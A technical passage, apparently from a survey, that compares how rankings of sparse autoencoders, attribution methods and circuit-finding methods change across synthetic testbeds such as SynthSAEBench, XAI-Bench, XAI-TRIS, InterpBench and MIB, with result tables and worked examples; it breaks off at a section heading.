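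1. Decide which features fire. The program draws one Gaussian number g_i per feature, and the numbers are correlated with each other. Feature i fires if g_i is above the threshold τ_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i), where p_i is the feature's firing probability and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A feature with a probability of 0.4 has a threshold of 0.25, and one with a probability of 0.0005 has a threshold of 3.29.
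2. Decide how strongly they fire. The strength is c_i = max(0, μ_i + σ_i ε_i), where ε_i is standard normal noise.
3. Apply the hierarchy. A child feature gets a strength of zero unless its parent is active. If several children of one parent fire, the program keeps one at random. It then multiplies the child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's average, so that "golden retriever" is strong when "dog" is strong.
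4. Add up the active directions: a = sum of c_i d_i + b, where b is a constant offset.

The third step removes many firings, so the program first raises the children's probabilities. For example, if a child's target probability is 0.01 and its parent's is 0.1, the program draws the child with probability 0.1, and the third step then removes the nine-tenths of its firings where the parent is absent. The program also corrects for competition between siblings.

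By default, the simulator has 16,384 features in a hidden space of 768 dimensions. Firing probabilities fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 along a power law, and an average of 34 features are active per input. Average feature strength ranges from 5.0 for the most frequent features to 4.0 for the rarest. There are 128 trees of features, in which each parent has four children and the deepest features are three levels below the root.

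Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by finding the largest absolute cosine similarity between each feature's direction and any other feature's, then averaging over all features. The average is about 0.15 in the default testbed, and they estimate that it would be about the same in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, if the model had a billion features.

The recommended dictionary size is 4,096, a quarter of the number of features, because researchers expect SAEs for language models to have fewer units than the model has features. The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 active features, so 25 is the natural L0 for an SAE of this size.

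### The scores

Explained variance measures reconstruction. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Researchers can also compute it on a real language model, unlike the other scores below.

Two other scores use the ground truth. The direction match, which the paper calls MCC, pairs each SAE direction with a different planted direction so that the total overlap is as large as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. F1, the combination of precision and recall used in the causal discovery tests, measures how well each unit detects the planted feature closest to its direction, averaged over all units.

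The documentation by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gives results at two values of L0:

| SAE type | Explained variance, L0 25 | F1, L0 25 | Direction match, L0 25 | F1, L0 20 | Direction match, L0 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.746 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.753 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.743 |
| L1 | 0.765 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.578 | 0.583 |
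| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 0.444 | 0.675 |

Seed noise is small. The standard deviation over five seeds is below 0.005 for every number in the table.

The ranking of sparse autoencoders depends heavily on the score used. Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction and the worst F1, while Matryoshka has the best F1 and the second-worst reconstruction. At an L0 of 25, Kendall's tau between the F1 and explained-variance rankings is −0.2. A researcher therefore has to specify the score before testing whether a ranking survives a change of testbed.

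No SAE came near a perfect F1. The features are not hard to detect, since simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974. (They covered only the 4,096 most frequent features.)

### Hidden dimension

The width sweep kept all 16,384 features and changed the hidden dimension from 256 to 1,536. For random directions, the probability that a feature's largest overlap is at most x is

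[F_D(x²)]^(N − 1)

where N is the number of features, D the hidden dimension, and F_D the distribution function of the squared cosine similarity of two random directions. By this formula, the average largest overlap is about 0.26 at a hidden dimension of 256 and 0.11 at 1,536.

Crowding should improve Matching Pursuit's reconstruction. An ordinary encoder picks all its units at once by a fixed linear rule, whereas Matching Pursuit picks them one at a time, each based on the error that remains. When thousands of directions overlap in a small space, it can usually find one that reduces this error, whether or not the corresponding feature fired.

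The results agree. As the space became more crowded, explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit and fell for the other four types. Matching Pursuit's F1 and direction match fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it overfits to the overlaps. In terms of the interaction score, a narrow testbed favors Matching Pursuit on reconstruction and penalizes it on feature recovery. Its lead on reconstruction must shrink as the space widens, because its explained variance falls while that of the others rises.

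The researchers also scaled the number of training samples in this sweep by (D/768)^0.6, following a published recommendation, so the SAEs were trained on about 103 million samples on the narrowest testbed and about 303 million on the widest. Less training might explain some of the fall in the other types' scores at small widths, but it would not explain why Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved.

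### Firing probability and L0

Sparsity can mean the number of features that fire in the testbed or the number of units that the SAE may use (its L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied both together, multiplying all firing probabilities and the SAEs' L0 by the same constant. When they halved the probabilities, for example, they set L0 to 12.5. The rankings barely changed. Matryoshka still led on F1 and direction match, and Matching Pursuit still led on reconstruction.

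This sweep always gave the SAEs a suitable L0. On a real model nobody knows the right value, so the effect of a wrong L0 matters too. The table above shows that a wrong L0 can flip a ranking. At L0 25, Matryoshka leads BatchTopK on direction match by 0.035. At L0 20, BatchTopK leads by 0.007, which is small but about seven standard errors. Matryoshka still leads on F1, but its lead shrinks from 0.148 to 0.042.

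Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame Matryoshka's decline at low L0 on dead units, which almost never fire. They had already reduced the problem, but not removed it, by changing the part of training that revives these units. BatchTopK and JumpReLU have a better F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25. The documentation attributes this to feature absorption, in which a general unit stops firing on inputs where a more specific unit fires, so the SAE needs fewer active units.

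### Why a low L0 mixes features

A low L0 also damages what the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied this on much smaller testbeds. One had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each firing 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE, started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8, moved away from it, and the units for the other four features each took on part of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative part, and when there was no correlation, the features did not mix.

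A simplified version of their proof shows why. Take two features with directions f₁ and f₂ at right angles and equal strength m, and an SAE that may use only one unit per input. Unit 2 points along f₂. Unit 1 points along αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂, scaled to length 1, so α = 1 is the correct answer. When only f₁ fires, the squared error is

m²(1 − α)² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

and when both fire, it is

m²(1 − 2α)² / (α² + (1 − α)²)

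With α = 1, the error is 0 when f₁ fires alone and m² when the two features fire together. With α = 0.9, these errors are about 0.012m² and 0.78m². The slightly wrong unit therefore increases the error by 0.012m² each time f₁ fires alone and reduces it by 0.22m² each time the features fire together. Its total error is lower if the features fire together at least one-eighteenth as often as f₁ fires alone. Training reduces the error, so in that case it moves the unit away from the correct direction.

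A larger testbed, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, shows how this can mislead a comparison. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE with mixed features had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88. Ranking the two by reconstruction at that L0 would therefore favor the wrong SAE. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing but left many units correct, while setting it too low affected every unit.

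The choice of L0 may hurt some types of SAE more than others. In JumpReLU SAEs trained on this testbed, L0 tended to stay near the true value over a wide range of sparsity penalties. BatchTopK has no such tendency, because the researcher sets its L0 directly. A study that lets each type settle on its own L0 could therefore rank the types differently from the SynthSAEBench sweeps, which forced them all to the same L0.

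### Correlation

The mixing result suggests that stronger correlation should hurt feature recovery and help reconstruction, and on SynthSAEBench both effects appeared but were small. As correlation strength went from 0 to 0.25, explained variance rose for every SAE type except Matryoshka, F1 fell a little, and the direction match showed no clear trend. The order of the SAE types stayed the same, and the rank of the correlations made almost no difference.

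The range of correlations in these sweeps is much narrower than it looks, however. The generator builds the correlation matrix as

Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ)

F has one row per feature and r columns, where r is the rank. Its entries are standard normal numbers multiplied by the strength s, and δ fills in the diagonal so that every feature has a variance of 1. The correlation between two features is then a sum of r products of these entries, with a typical size of s²√r. The default strength of 0.1 and rank of 25 give a typical correlation of only 0.05.

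Correlations stay weak even at the high end of the sweep, because the program scales down the whole matrix F whenever an entry of δ would otherwise fall below 0.01. With 16,384 features and a rank of 25, this scaling should start at a strength of about 0.125. If the program follows the published formula, every strength from 0.125 to 0.25 gives nearly the same data, with a typical correlation of about 0.08.

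The rank sweep has a similar limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected it to have little effect because, they write, rank changes the pattern of correlations and not their strength. By the formula, the typical correlation does rise between rank 1 and rank 100, but only from 0.006 to 0.06. Both values are far below the 0.4 that caused clear mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*.

These two sweeps show that the order survives weak correlation. The hierarchy adds much stronger dependence, since a child never fires without its parent, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the hierarchy and the overlaps hide the effect of the random correlations. In a further sweep, they gave each parent two children instead of four and let the trees grow six levels deep instead of three. By the same counting, this raises the number of features in the trees from 10,880 to 16,256, which is nearly all the features.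 Matryoshka, which its inventors designed for general and specific features, again led on F1 and direction match. Matching Pursuit led on reconstruction, BatchTopK and JumpReLU came in between, and L1 did poorly on every measure.

They did not report a sweep with strong correlations between features in different trees. Such correlations are plausible in language, where a legal term and a formal tone often occur together though neither is a kind of the other.

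### The exception

In the last sweep, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same spread of firing strength and raised that spread from 0.5 to 10, while the average strength stayed between 4 and 5. F1 and explained variance fell for every type of autoencoder at the largest spreads, because weak firings are hard to tell from overlap with other features. The direction match improved for every type, because occasional very strong firings make a feature's direction easier to find.

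In the clearest ranking reversal in the SynthSAEBench sweeps, L1 SAEs go from the worst direction match of any SAE type in the default testbed (0.604, against 0.793 for Matryoshka) to the best at high spread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they don't know the reason.

The flip matters less if real features never vary this much, and the top of the range is extreme. With an average strength of 4.5 and a spread of 10, about a third of the draws fall below zero, and the program sets them to zero. The paper's definition still labels these as firings, so an SAE would have to detect features that added nothing to the activation, which would lower every type's F1. The direction match does not depend on those labels, so they do not explain L1's result on it.

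### A testbed where TopK wins

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler and more crowded testbed. It has 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and the features fire independently, with no hierarchy. The paper tests TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. Each SAE had 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, matching the testbed, so none had too few units or the wrong L0.

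In one of the two variants, every feature fires with the same probability of 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities range from about 0.000003 to 0.06, to imitate the rare features found in practice. An average of 20 features fire in both variants.

With equal probabilities, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three methods recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK unit. With unequal probabilities, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them frequent ones.

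TopK still ranked first after the firing probabilities changed, although it recovered less than half as many features. This ranking contradicts an expectation in *Sparse but Wrong*, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested BatchTopK and assumed that the results would carry over to TopK because the two are so similar. Their SynthSAEBench ranking is unaffected because they did not include TopK in those tests.

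Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to TopK's stricter rule, which fixes the number of active units on every input and so leaves less room for alternative solutions. One might have expected BatchTopK to do better, because the number of active features in their testbed varies by about four or five either way from input to input, and BatchTopK can follow that variation while TopK can't.

### The same testbed, in a different order

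The two testbeds differ in almost every design factor, so a disagreement between them would not be surprising. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again recovered features best. For the three types that both groups tested, the table compares their results with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. "Nearest match" is Korznikov and colleagues' score, the average similarity between each planted feature and the closest SAE direction.

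| SAE type | Direction match, L0 20 | Direction match, L0 25 | Nearest match, L0 20 | Nearest match, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank Matryoshka first of the three at their recommended L0 of 25, while Korznikov and colleagues rank it last at both of their settings. Tau between those two orders is −1. At an L0 of 20, where the settings are closest, tau is −1/3, and the only agreement is that BatchTopK beats Matryoshka. Korznikov and colleagues don't report seed noise for these runs, so the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK at an L0 of 100, where they differ by 0.01, is uncertain. Matryoshka is last at that setting by 0.11, which is probably not due to chance.

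The data came from the same generator, so the features' overlaps, correlations and hierarchy cannot fully explain this disagreement. The remaining possible explanations are four differences in how the groups trained and scored the SAEs.

L0 explains part of the disagreement. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own results, BatchTopK is ahead of Matryoshka on direction match at an L0 of 20, and they warn of dead units there. But at the same L0, JumpReLU is clearly first in Korznikov and colleagues' results and last of the three in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. An L0 of 100 is also far above the average of 34 active features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have no results above an L0 of 45.

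The dictionary size probably differed as well. Korznikov and colleagues say they kept the hyperparameters of their own testbed, which could mean 3,200 units or, if they kept the ratio of 32 units per dimension, 24,576. The larger number seems more likely. TopK averaged 0.825 over all 16,384 features at an L0 of 100, and it could not have reached that average with 3,200 units, which could closely match at most a fifth of the features.

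With a larger dictionary, the direction match and the nearest match measure different things. The direction match of a 4,096-unit SAE covers only its 4,096 best pairs, so it leaves out three-quarters of the planted features, most of them rare. The nearest match weights every feature equally. An SAE type that learns common features very well and rare ones badly could lead on the direction match and come last on the nearest match. It is unknown whether Matryoshka is such a type on SynthSAEBench. On Korznikov and colleagues' testbed, it recovered slightly more medium-frequency features than the other types but missed some of the most frequent ones.

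The last difference is the training procedure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka its new method for reviving dead units and tuned JumpReLU's initial settings to do well on synthetic data. Such tuning favors the types that received it, as the changed decision rule favored FoundCause in the causal discovery benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how the AI model Claude searched for better SAEs on the default SynthSAEBench data. An SAE that wins after such a search may have adapted to that one variant of the data, and the researchers had not yet checked whether the improvements carry over to language models.

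Reconstruction scores suggest that training matters for TopK's lead too. On SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK 80%. BatchTopK's limit is looser, since an SAE that used exactly 20 units on every input would also satisfy it. If the looser limit had let BatchTopK find a wrong solution with a lower error, its reconstruction should have been better than TopK's. It was worse, which suggests that training got stuck. (The argument is not airtight, because BatchTopK keeps the most active units in a batch, and those are not always the ones that reduce the error most.)

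### What remains untested

Nobody has changed these four factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the disagreement. The easiest next step would be to compute both scores on the SAEs that each group has already trained. If Matryoshka led on the direction match and trailed on the nearest match for the same SAEs, the choice of score would explain the reversal without any difference in training.

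The testbeds also leave a range of crowding untested. In Korznikov and colleagues' testbed, the average largest overlap is about 0.37 by the formula for random directions, well above the 0.26 at the crowded end of the SynthSAEBench width sweep. TopK still found 99.9% of the features there, so crowding alone does not make them impossible to find. But it could still determine which of the other types fail. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka failed almost completely on that testbed, which is much worse than anything they did on SynthSAEBench.

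TopK's own rank is uncertain for a different reason. Korznikov and colleagues call its advantage an artifact of their simplified testbed because it disappeared on a language model. But TopK also won on SynthSAEBench, which has the correlations and hierarchy that their testbed lacks, so leaving these out did not cause the advantage. TopK has now led on two generators and under two distributions of firing probability, but always with one group's training procedure.

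## Do rankings of attribution and circuit-finding methods survive changes in correlation and nonlinearity?

Attribution methods score how much each input mattered to a prediction, and the ranking of these methods changes with correlation and nonlinearity. Circuit-finding methods locate the part of a network that does a task. The circuit studies described here compared networks and tasks but did not vary correlation or nonlinearity separately. In these studies, broad groups of methods kept their order better than individual methods did.

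An attribution method takes one prediction, such as a refused loan, and gives each input a score meant to reflect its contribution. A researcher can set the correct answer in advance by writing the rule that produces the labels, or by drawing the object the model must recognize at known pixels.

Circuit finding treats a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word's activations. The edges are the connections between nodes, and a circuit is a subset of those edges. To plant a circuit, a researcher builds or trains a network to run a chosen algorithm on chosen components, so the correct edges are known.

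### Two correlated inputs, one of them unused

Suppose a model's output equals its first input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On one row of data, both inputs equal 1, so the output is 1.

Many attribution methods approximate Shapley values. To compute the Shapley value of an input, we reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much the expected output changes when we reveal that input, and average over all possible orders. With nothing revealed, the expected output is 0. Revealing x₁ raises it to 1. Revealing only x₂ raises it to 0.8, because x₁ is 0.8 on average when x₂ is 1. The credits are therefore

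credit for x₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6

credit for x₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

The unused input gets 40% of the credit. At a correlation of 0.99 it would get 49.5%.

Other methods treat the inputs as independent. Revealing x₂ then leaves the expected output at 0, and the credits are 1 and 0. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) recommends this version for explaining why a model refused a loan. It recommends the version that accounts for correlation for finding out which genes affect the response to a drug, which is a question about the data rather than the model.

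A benchmark's author has to choose one of these versions as the ground truth, and the choice can determine which method ranks highest. SHAP assumes independent inputs, while its variant SHAPR allows for dependence. A benchmark that accounts for correlation favors SHAPR, and one that assumes independence would probably favor SHAP.

### XAI-Bench

Liu and colleagues built XAI-Bench, a testbed whose basic datasets have five inputs, with the same correlation, ρ, between every pair. The labels follow one of four types of rule: linear, piecewise constant, piecewise linear or nonlinear additive. The nonlinear additive rule sums a sine, an absolute value, a square and an exponential, each of a different input, and ignores the fifth.

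The researchers evaluated eight methods, including a control that assigns random weights, on five scores. The table shows two of the scores on three datasets. "Shapley match" is the correlation between a method's weights and the exact Shapley values, which can be computed because the distribution of the inputs is known. ROAR removes the inputs that a method ranks highest, retrains the model and measures the effect. The wine and forest fire datasets are simulations that copy the correlations between inputs in real data.

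| Method | Shapley match, nonlinear additive (ρ = 0.5) | Shapley match, wine | Shapley match, forest fires | ROAR, nonlinear additive (ρ = 0.5) | ROAR, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.945 | not run | 0.465 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.455 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.779 | 0.432 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.685 | 0.804 | 0.432 | 0.818 |
| Random control | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.380 | 0.698 |
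| L2X | −0.014 | −0.108 | 0.031 | 0.365 | 0.664 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | −0.064 | 0.105 | 0.329 | 0.625 |

LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction, and MAPLE does something similar with a chosen neighborhood of the training data. L2X learns which inputs carry the most information about the output. It normally trains on a million examples, but Liu and colleagues trained it on 1,000, so its low rank is weak evidence about the method's quality.

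On Shapley match, Kendall's tau between the nonlinear additive and wine rankings is 0.90, even though the label rule and inputs differ and the model changes from a neural network to a decision tree. On ROAR, tau is only 0.29. SHAPR goes from first to last, falling below the random control by much more than the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can give misleading results when inputs are strongly correlated. The two-input example suggests that this happens because SHAPR credits inputs that largely duplicate others, and a retrained model loses little when one of the duplicates is removed.

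The choice of score can also reorder the methods on one dataset. On the nonlinear additive data, breakDown ranks last on Shapley match but first on monotonicity, which checks whether adding inputs in order of their weight has a steadily changing effect on the output. The tau between the two rankings is −0.05. Liu and colleagues point out that breakDown picks inputs greedily by their effect on the output, which suits the monotonicity score. But the monotonicity scores range only from 0.517 to 0.562, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so much of that ranking could be noise.

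The researchers raised the correlation ρ from 0 to 0.99 and measured faithfulness, the correlation between a method's weights and the change in output when each input is removed. With a linear rule and no correlation between inputs, most methods scored above 0.9. Scores generally fell as ρ rose. LIME lost up to about 90% of its score at a ρ of 0.99, while MAPLE stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant data. On the nonlinear additive data at a ρ of 0.5, LIME led MAPLE by only 0.524 to 0.478, so a much smaller drop in LIME's score would put MAPLE ahead.

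Some of this decline probably comes from the score, which "removes" an input by replacing it with values predicted from the other inputs. In the two-input example, removing x₁ changes the output by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, but without correlation it would change the output by 1. A method that assumes independence gives x₁ a weight of 1 in both cases. Raising the correlation therefore changes the correct answer and also makes it harder to find.

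MAPLE's rank also depends on the type of model it explains. Its faithfulness is 0.478 for the neural network on the nonlinear additive data but 0.034, close to the random control, for the decision tree on the wine data.

### Linear and nonlinear tasks in XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, varied nonlinearity and correlation together. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. The model has to assign each image to one of two classes, and the correct explanation consists of the pixels covered by the shapes. There are four tasks:

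- In the linear task, a T in one corner means one class and an L in the opposite corner means the other.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places, but the generator multiplies them into the background instead of adding them.
- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether both are lighter or darker than the background or one of each.

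Each task has three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent; smoothed noise, in which neighboring pixels are correlated; and photographs. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of model for each combination of task and background.

Clark and colleagues added the smoothed noise to create suppressor variables. A suppressor has no information about the class by itself but helps the model cancel out noise. Suppose x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the model computes x₁ − x₂ to recover the signal. If signal and noise both equal 1, a method that treats the inputs as independent gives x₁ a credit of 2 and x₂ a credit of −1. They count the credit for x₂ as a false positive because they consider an input important only if it is statistically associated with the class.

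This definition is debatable, since the model does use x₂. The earlier example is the reverse case, because there x₂ is associated with the output but the model ignores it. In both cases, scoring by what the model uses gives a different answer for x₂ than scoring by what is associated with the target. XAI-TRIS therefore ranks methods by a different criterion than a ranking based on what the model computes.

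No method was best in every setting, and in most settings the methods scored about the same. The clearest change in rank involved PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to handle suppressors. Both did well on the linear task and best on XOR, where both shapes are always present in fixed positions, but they did not generalize well to most of the other nonlinear settings, especially the rigid task. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures the increase in error, did well in many settings when the model was a convolutional network but poorly when it was a multilayer perceptron.

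Smoothing the background noise lowered most methods' scores. With smoothed backgrounds, nearly all the methods scored below a Laplace filter on the rigid and XOR tasks, even though the filter only detects edges in an image and doesn't use the model. As with RandomRegress in causal discovery, the ranking of methods that score below such a control means little.

The tasks differed in the strength of the shapes relative to the background, as well as in nonlinearity. Clark and colleagues adjusted this strength until the models reached at least 80% accuracy on average, though they acknowledge that they could have kept it fixed instead. On white noise, the signal weight was 0.03 for the linear task and 0.575 for the rigid task, about 19 times as high. Differences in results between those two tasks may therefore come from how visible the shapes were. The XOR task gives a cleaner test of correlation,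 because the weight was 0.1 for both white and smoothed noise.

Later work has mostly extended these testbeds. Clark, Wilming and Dox (2024), in *EXACT*, collected several such datasets and scoring metrics on one platform and again found that popular methods often struggled to beat random baselines. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses XAI-TRIS alongside brain scans with artificial lesions, and tunes each method's settings on separate data before scoring it. This makes the comparison fairer than the original, which ran most methods with default settings.

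### Compiled and trained circuits

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers know the program, they also know the circuit. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

Compiled transformers are unlike trained ones, however. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they have no superposition. A method tuned on such networks might fail on ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to run the same programs. Their training repeats three steps:

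1. Run the network on one input, but replace the activation of a planted component with its value from another input. Penalize the network if its output differs from the output of the program after the same replacement.
2. Replace the activation of a component outside the planted circuit, and penalize any departure from the correct output.
3. Run the network without replacements and penalize wrong answers.

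Without step 2, components outside the planted circuit still affected the output, so the list of supposedly correct edges was wrong. The collection has 86 networks, and the researchers compared five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main ones.

ACDC goes through the network from output to input, tests each edge by replacing its activation, and drops edges with little effect. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components as possible without harming performance, with versions for nodes and for edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. EAP with integrated gradients averages gradients taken at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

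ACDC did best on the trained networks, though not significantly better than EAP with integrated gradients. Edge subnetwork probing was close behind, node subnetwork probing was clearly worse than ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with the original ACDC study, which found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good on a few tasks, including compiled programs.

ACDC went from a tie to a clear lead, but no method overtook another by more than noise. The older study also included circuits that researchers had identified by hand in ordinary networks, so compiled networks alone did not produce the tie. A direct test would run the same methods on compiled and trained versions of the same programs and score them the same way.

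The training procedure may have influenced the ranking on the trained networks. Gupta and colleagues found that these networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they matched the programs perfectly. Subnetwork probing and EAP rely on gradients, but ACDC does not.

Small gradients hurt plain EAP more than EAP with integrated gradients. For example, suppose a component's effect on the output is min(x, 1), and replacing its activation moves x from 3 to 0. The output changes by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so plain EAP estimates no effect. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 3 to 0. The gradient is 1 for one third of that distance, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives the correct answer. A testbed with more components in such flat regions would favor integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues did not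 vary this property separately, so its effect on the ranking is unmeasured.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared circuit methods on four ordinary language models and on a network they trained to contain a known circuit, as in InterpBench. They trained that network on one of their tasks, indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

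On the planted circuit they measured AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Ordinary models have no list of true edges, so the researchers measured how well a circuit reproduces the behavior of the whole model:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score with every component replaced) / (score of the full model − score with every component replaced)

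The score is the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model. The researchers computed faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and measured the area between the resulting curve and 1, which they call the circuit-model distance. A lower distance is better.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, distance | Qwen-2.5, distance | Gemma-2, distance | Llama-3.1, distance |
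|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | not run | not run |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
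| Node patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |
| Random control | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The second to fourth rows differ in what replaces an activation: its value on a different input, its average, or a learned constant. Information flow routes compare the output of one component with the input of another and don't replace anything.

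For the ten methods without the control, tau between the rankings on the planted circuit and GPT-2 is 0.00, compared with 0.45 between the planted circuit and Qwen-2.5 and 0.41 between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. The ranking on the planted circuit therefore did not predict the ranking on GPT-2, and only modestly predicted the ranking on Qwen-2.5.

Much of the disagreement comes from exact edge patching, which measures the effect of replacing each edge directly instead of estimating it. It has the lowest distance on GPT-2 but is well behind EAP on Qwen-2.5, and it does worse than random scores on the planted circuit. It is better than EAP with average values by 0.27 on GPT-2 and worse by 0.31 on Qwen-2.5, on the same task and with the same score. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow, and note that it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what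 happens when many edges change together. Without exact edge patching, tau between GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 rises to 0.73, but tau between the planted circuit and GPT-2 reaches only 0.28.

The choice of score also causes disagreement. The distance measure replaces everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, taken from a different input, so it favors methods that used the same kind of replacement to find the circuit. On GPT-2, EAP has a distance of 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with average values. AUROC only compares edges with a list of the correct ones, and on the planted circuit it is slightly higher with average values (0.78) than with counterfactual values (0.73). Measuring the distance on the planted network as well would show how much of the change in ranking comes from the score.

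AUROC gaps of 0.05 between methods on the planted circuit may not be real either. The random control should get about 0.5, but it averages 0.44 over three seeds, and there is only one planted network.

The ranking of groups of methods was more stable. In Mueller and colleagues' results, EAP with counterfactual values and both versions with integrated gradients did better than the two node-level methods and information flow routes on all eleven combinations of language model and task, which included arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. The order within the leading group did change. Integrated gradients over activations beat plain EAP by 0.14 on Qwen-2.5 in the table, but trailed it by 0.19 on both sets of science questions with Llama-3.1. The scoring also puts the node-level methods at a disadvantage, because including one node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

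The benchmark's other track tests methods that locate a single concept, such as the position of the correct answer, in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions using a hypothesis about the model's algorithm, had the best average over layers in 19 of 20 comparisons. SAE directions did no better than single neurons. The ranking can change if one uses the best layer instead of the average. For the answer token in simple multiple-choice questions on Gemma-2, distributed alignment search averages 95 and the untransformed activation 61, but at the best layer they score 97 and 100.

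Newer methods have outperformed these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports that the most effective circuit-finding entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. For locating concepts, it reports that methods with nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements. Distributed alignment search uses only linear directions, so its lead over the original baselines does not show how it compares with nonlinear methods.

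## Does a ranking that survives every simulator variant hold on real systems?

A ranking can survive every variant of a simulator and still fail on real systems, because all the variants may share a false assumption. Methods that suit the assumption then win on every variant, which makes the ranking look more reliable than it is. FoundCause led on all three families of simulated SCMs but not on real tables.

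Suppose a researcher had tested NOTEARS on the usual linear SCMs, varying the number of variables, the edge density and the sample count. Every variant would have drawn its coefficients in the usual way, so NOTEARS could have benefited from the same artifact in all of them until someone changed how the coefficients were drawn, as Herman and colleagues did.

### What every SAE testbed variant has in common

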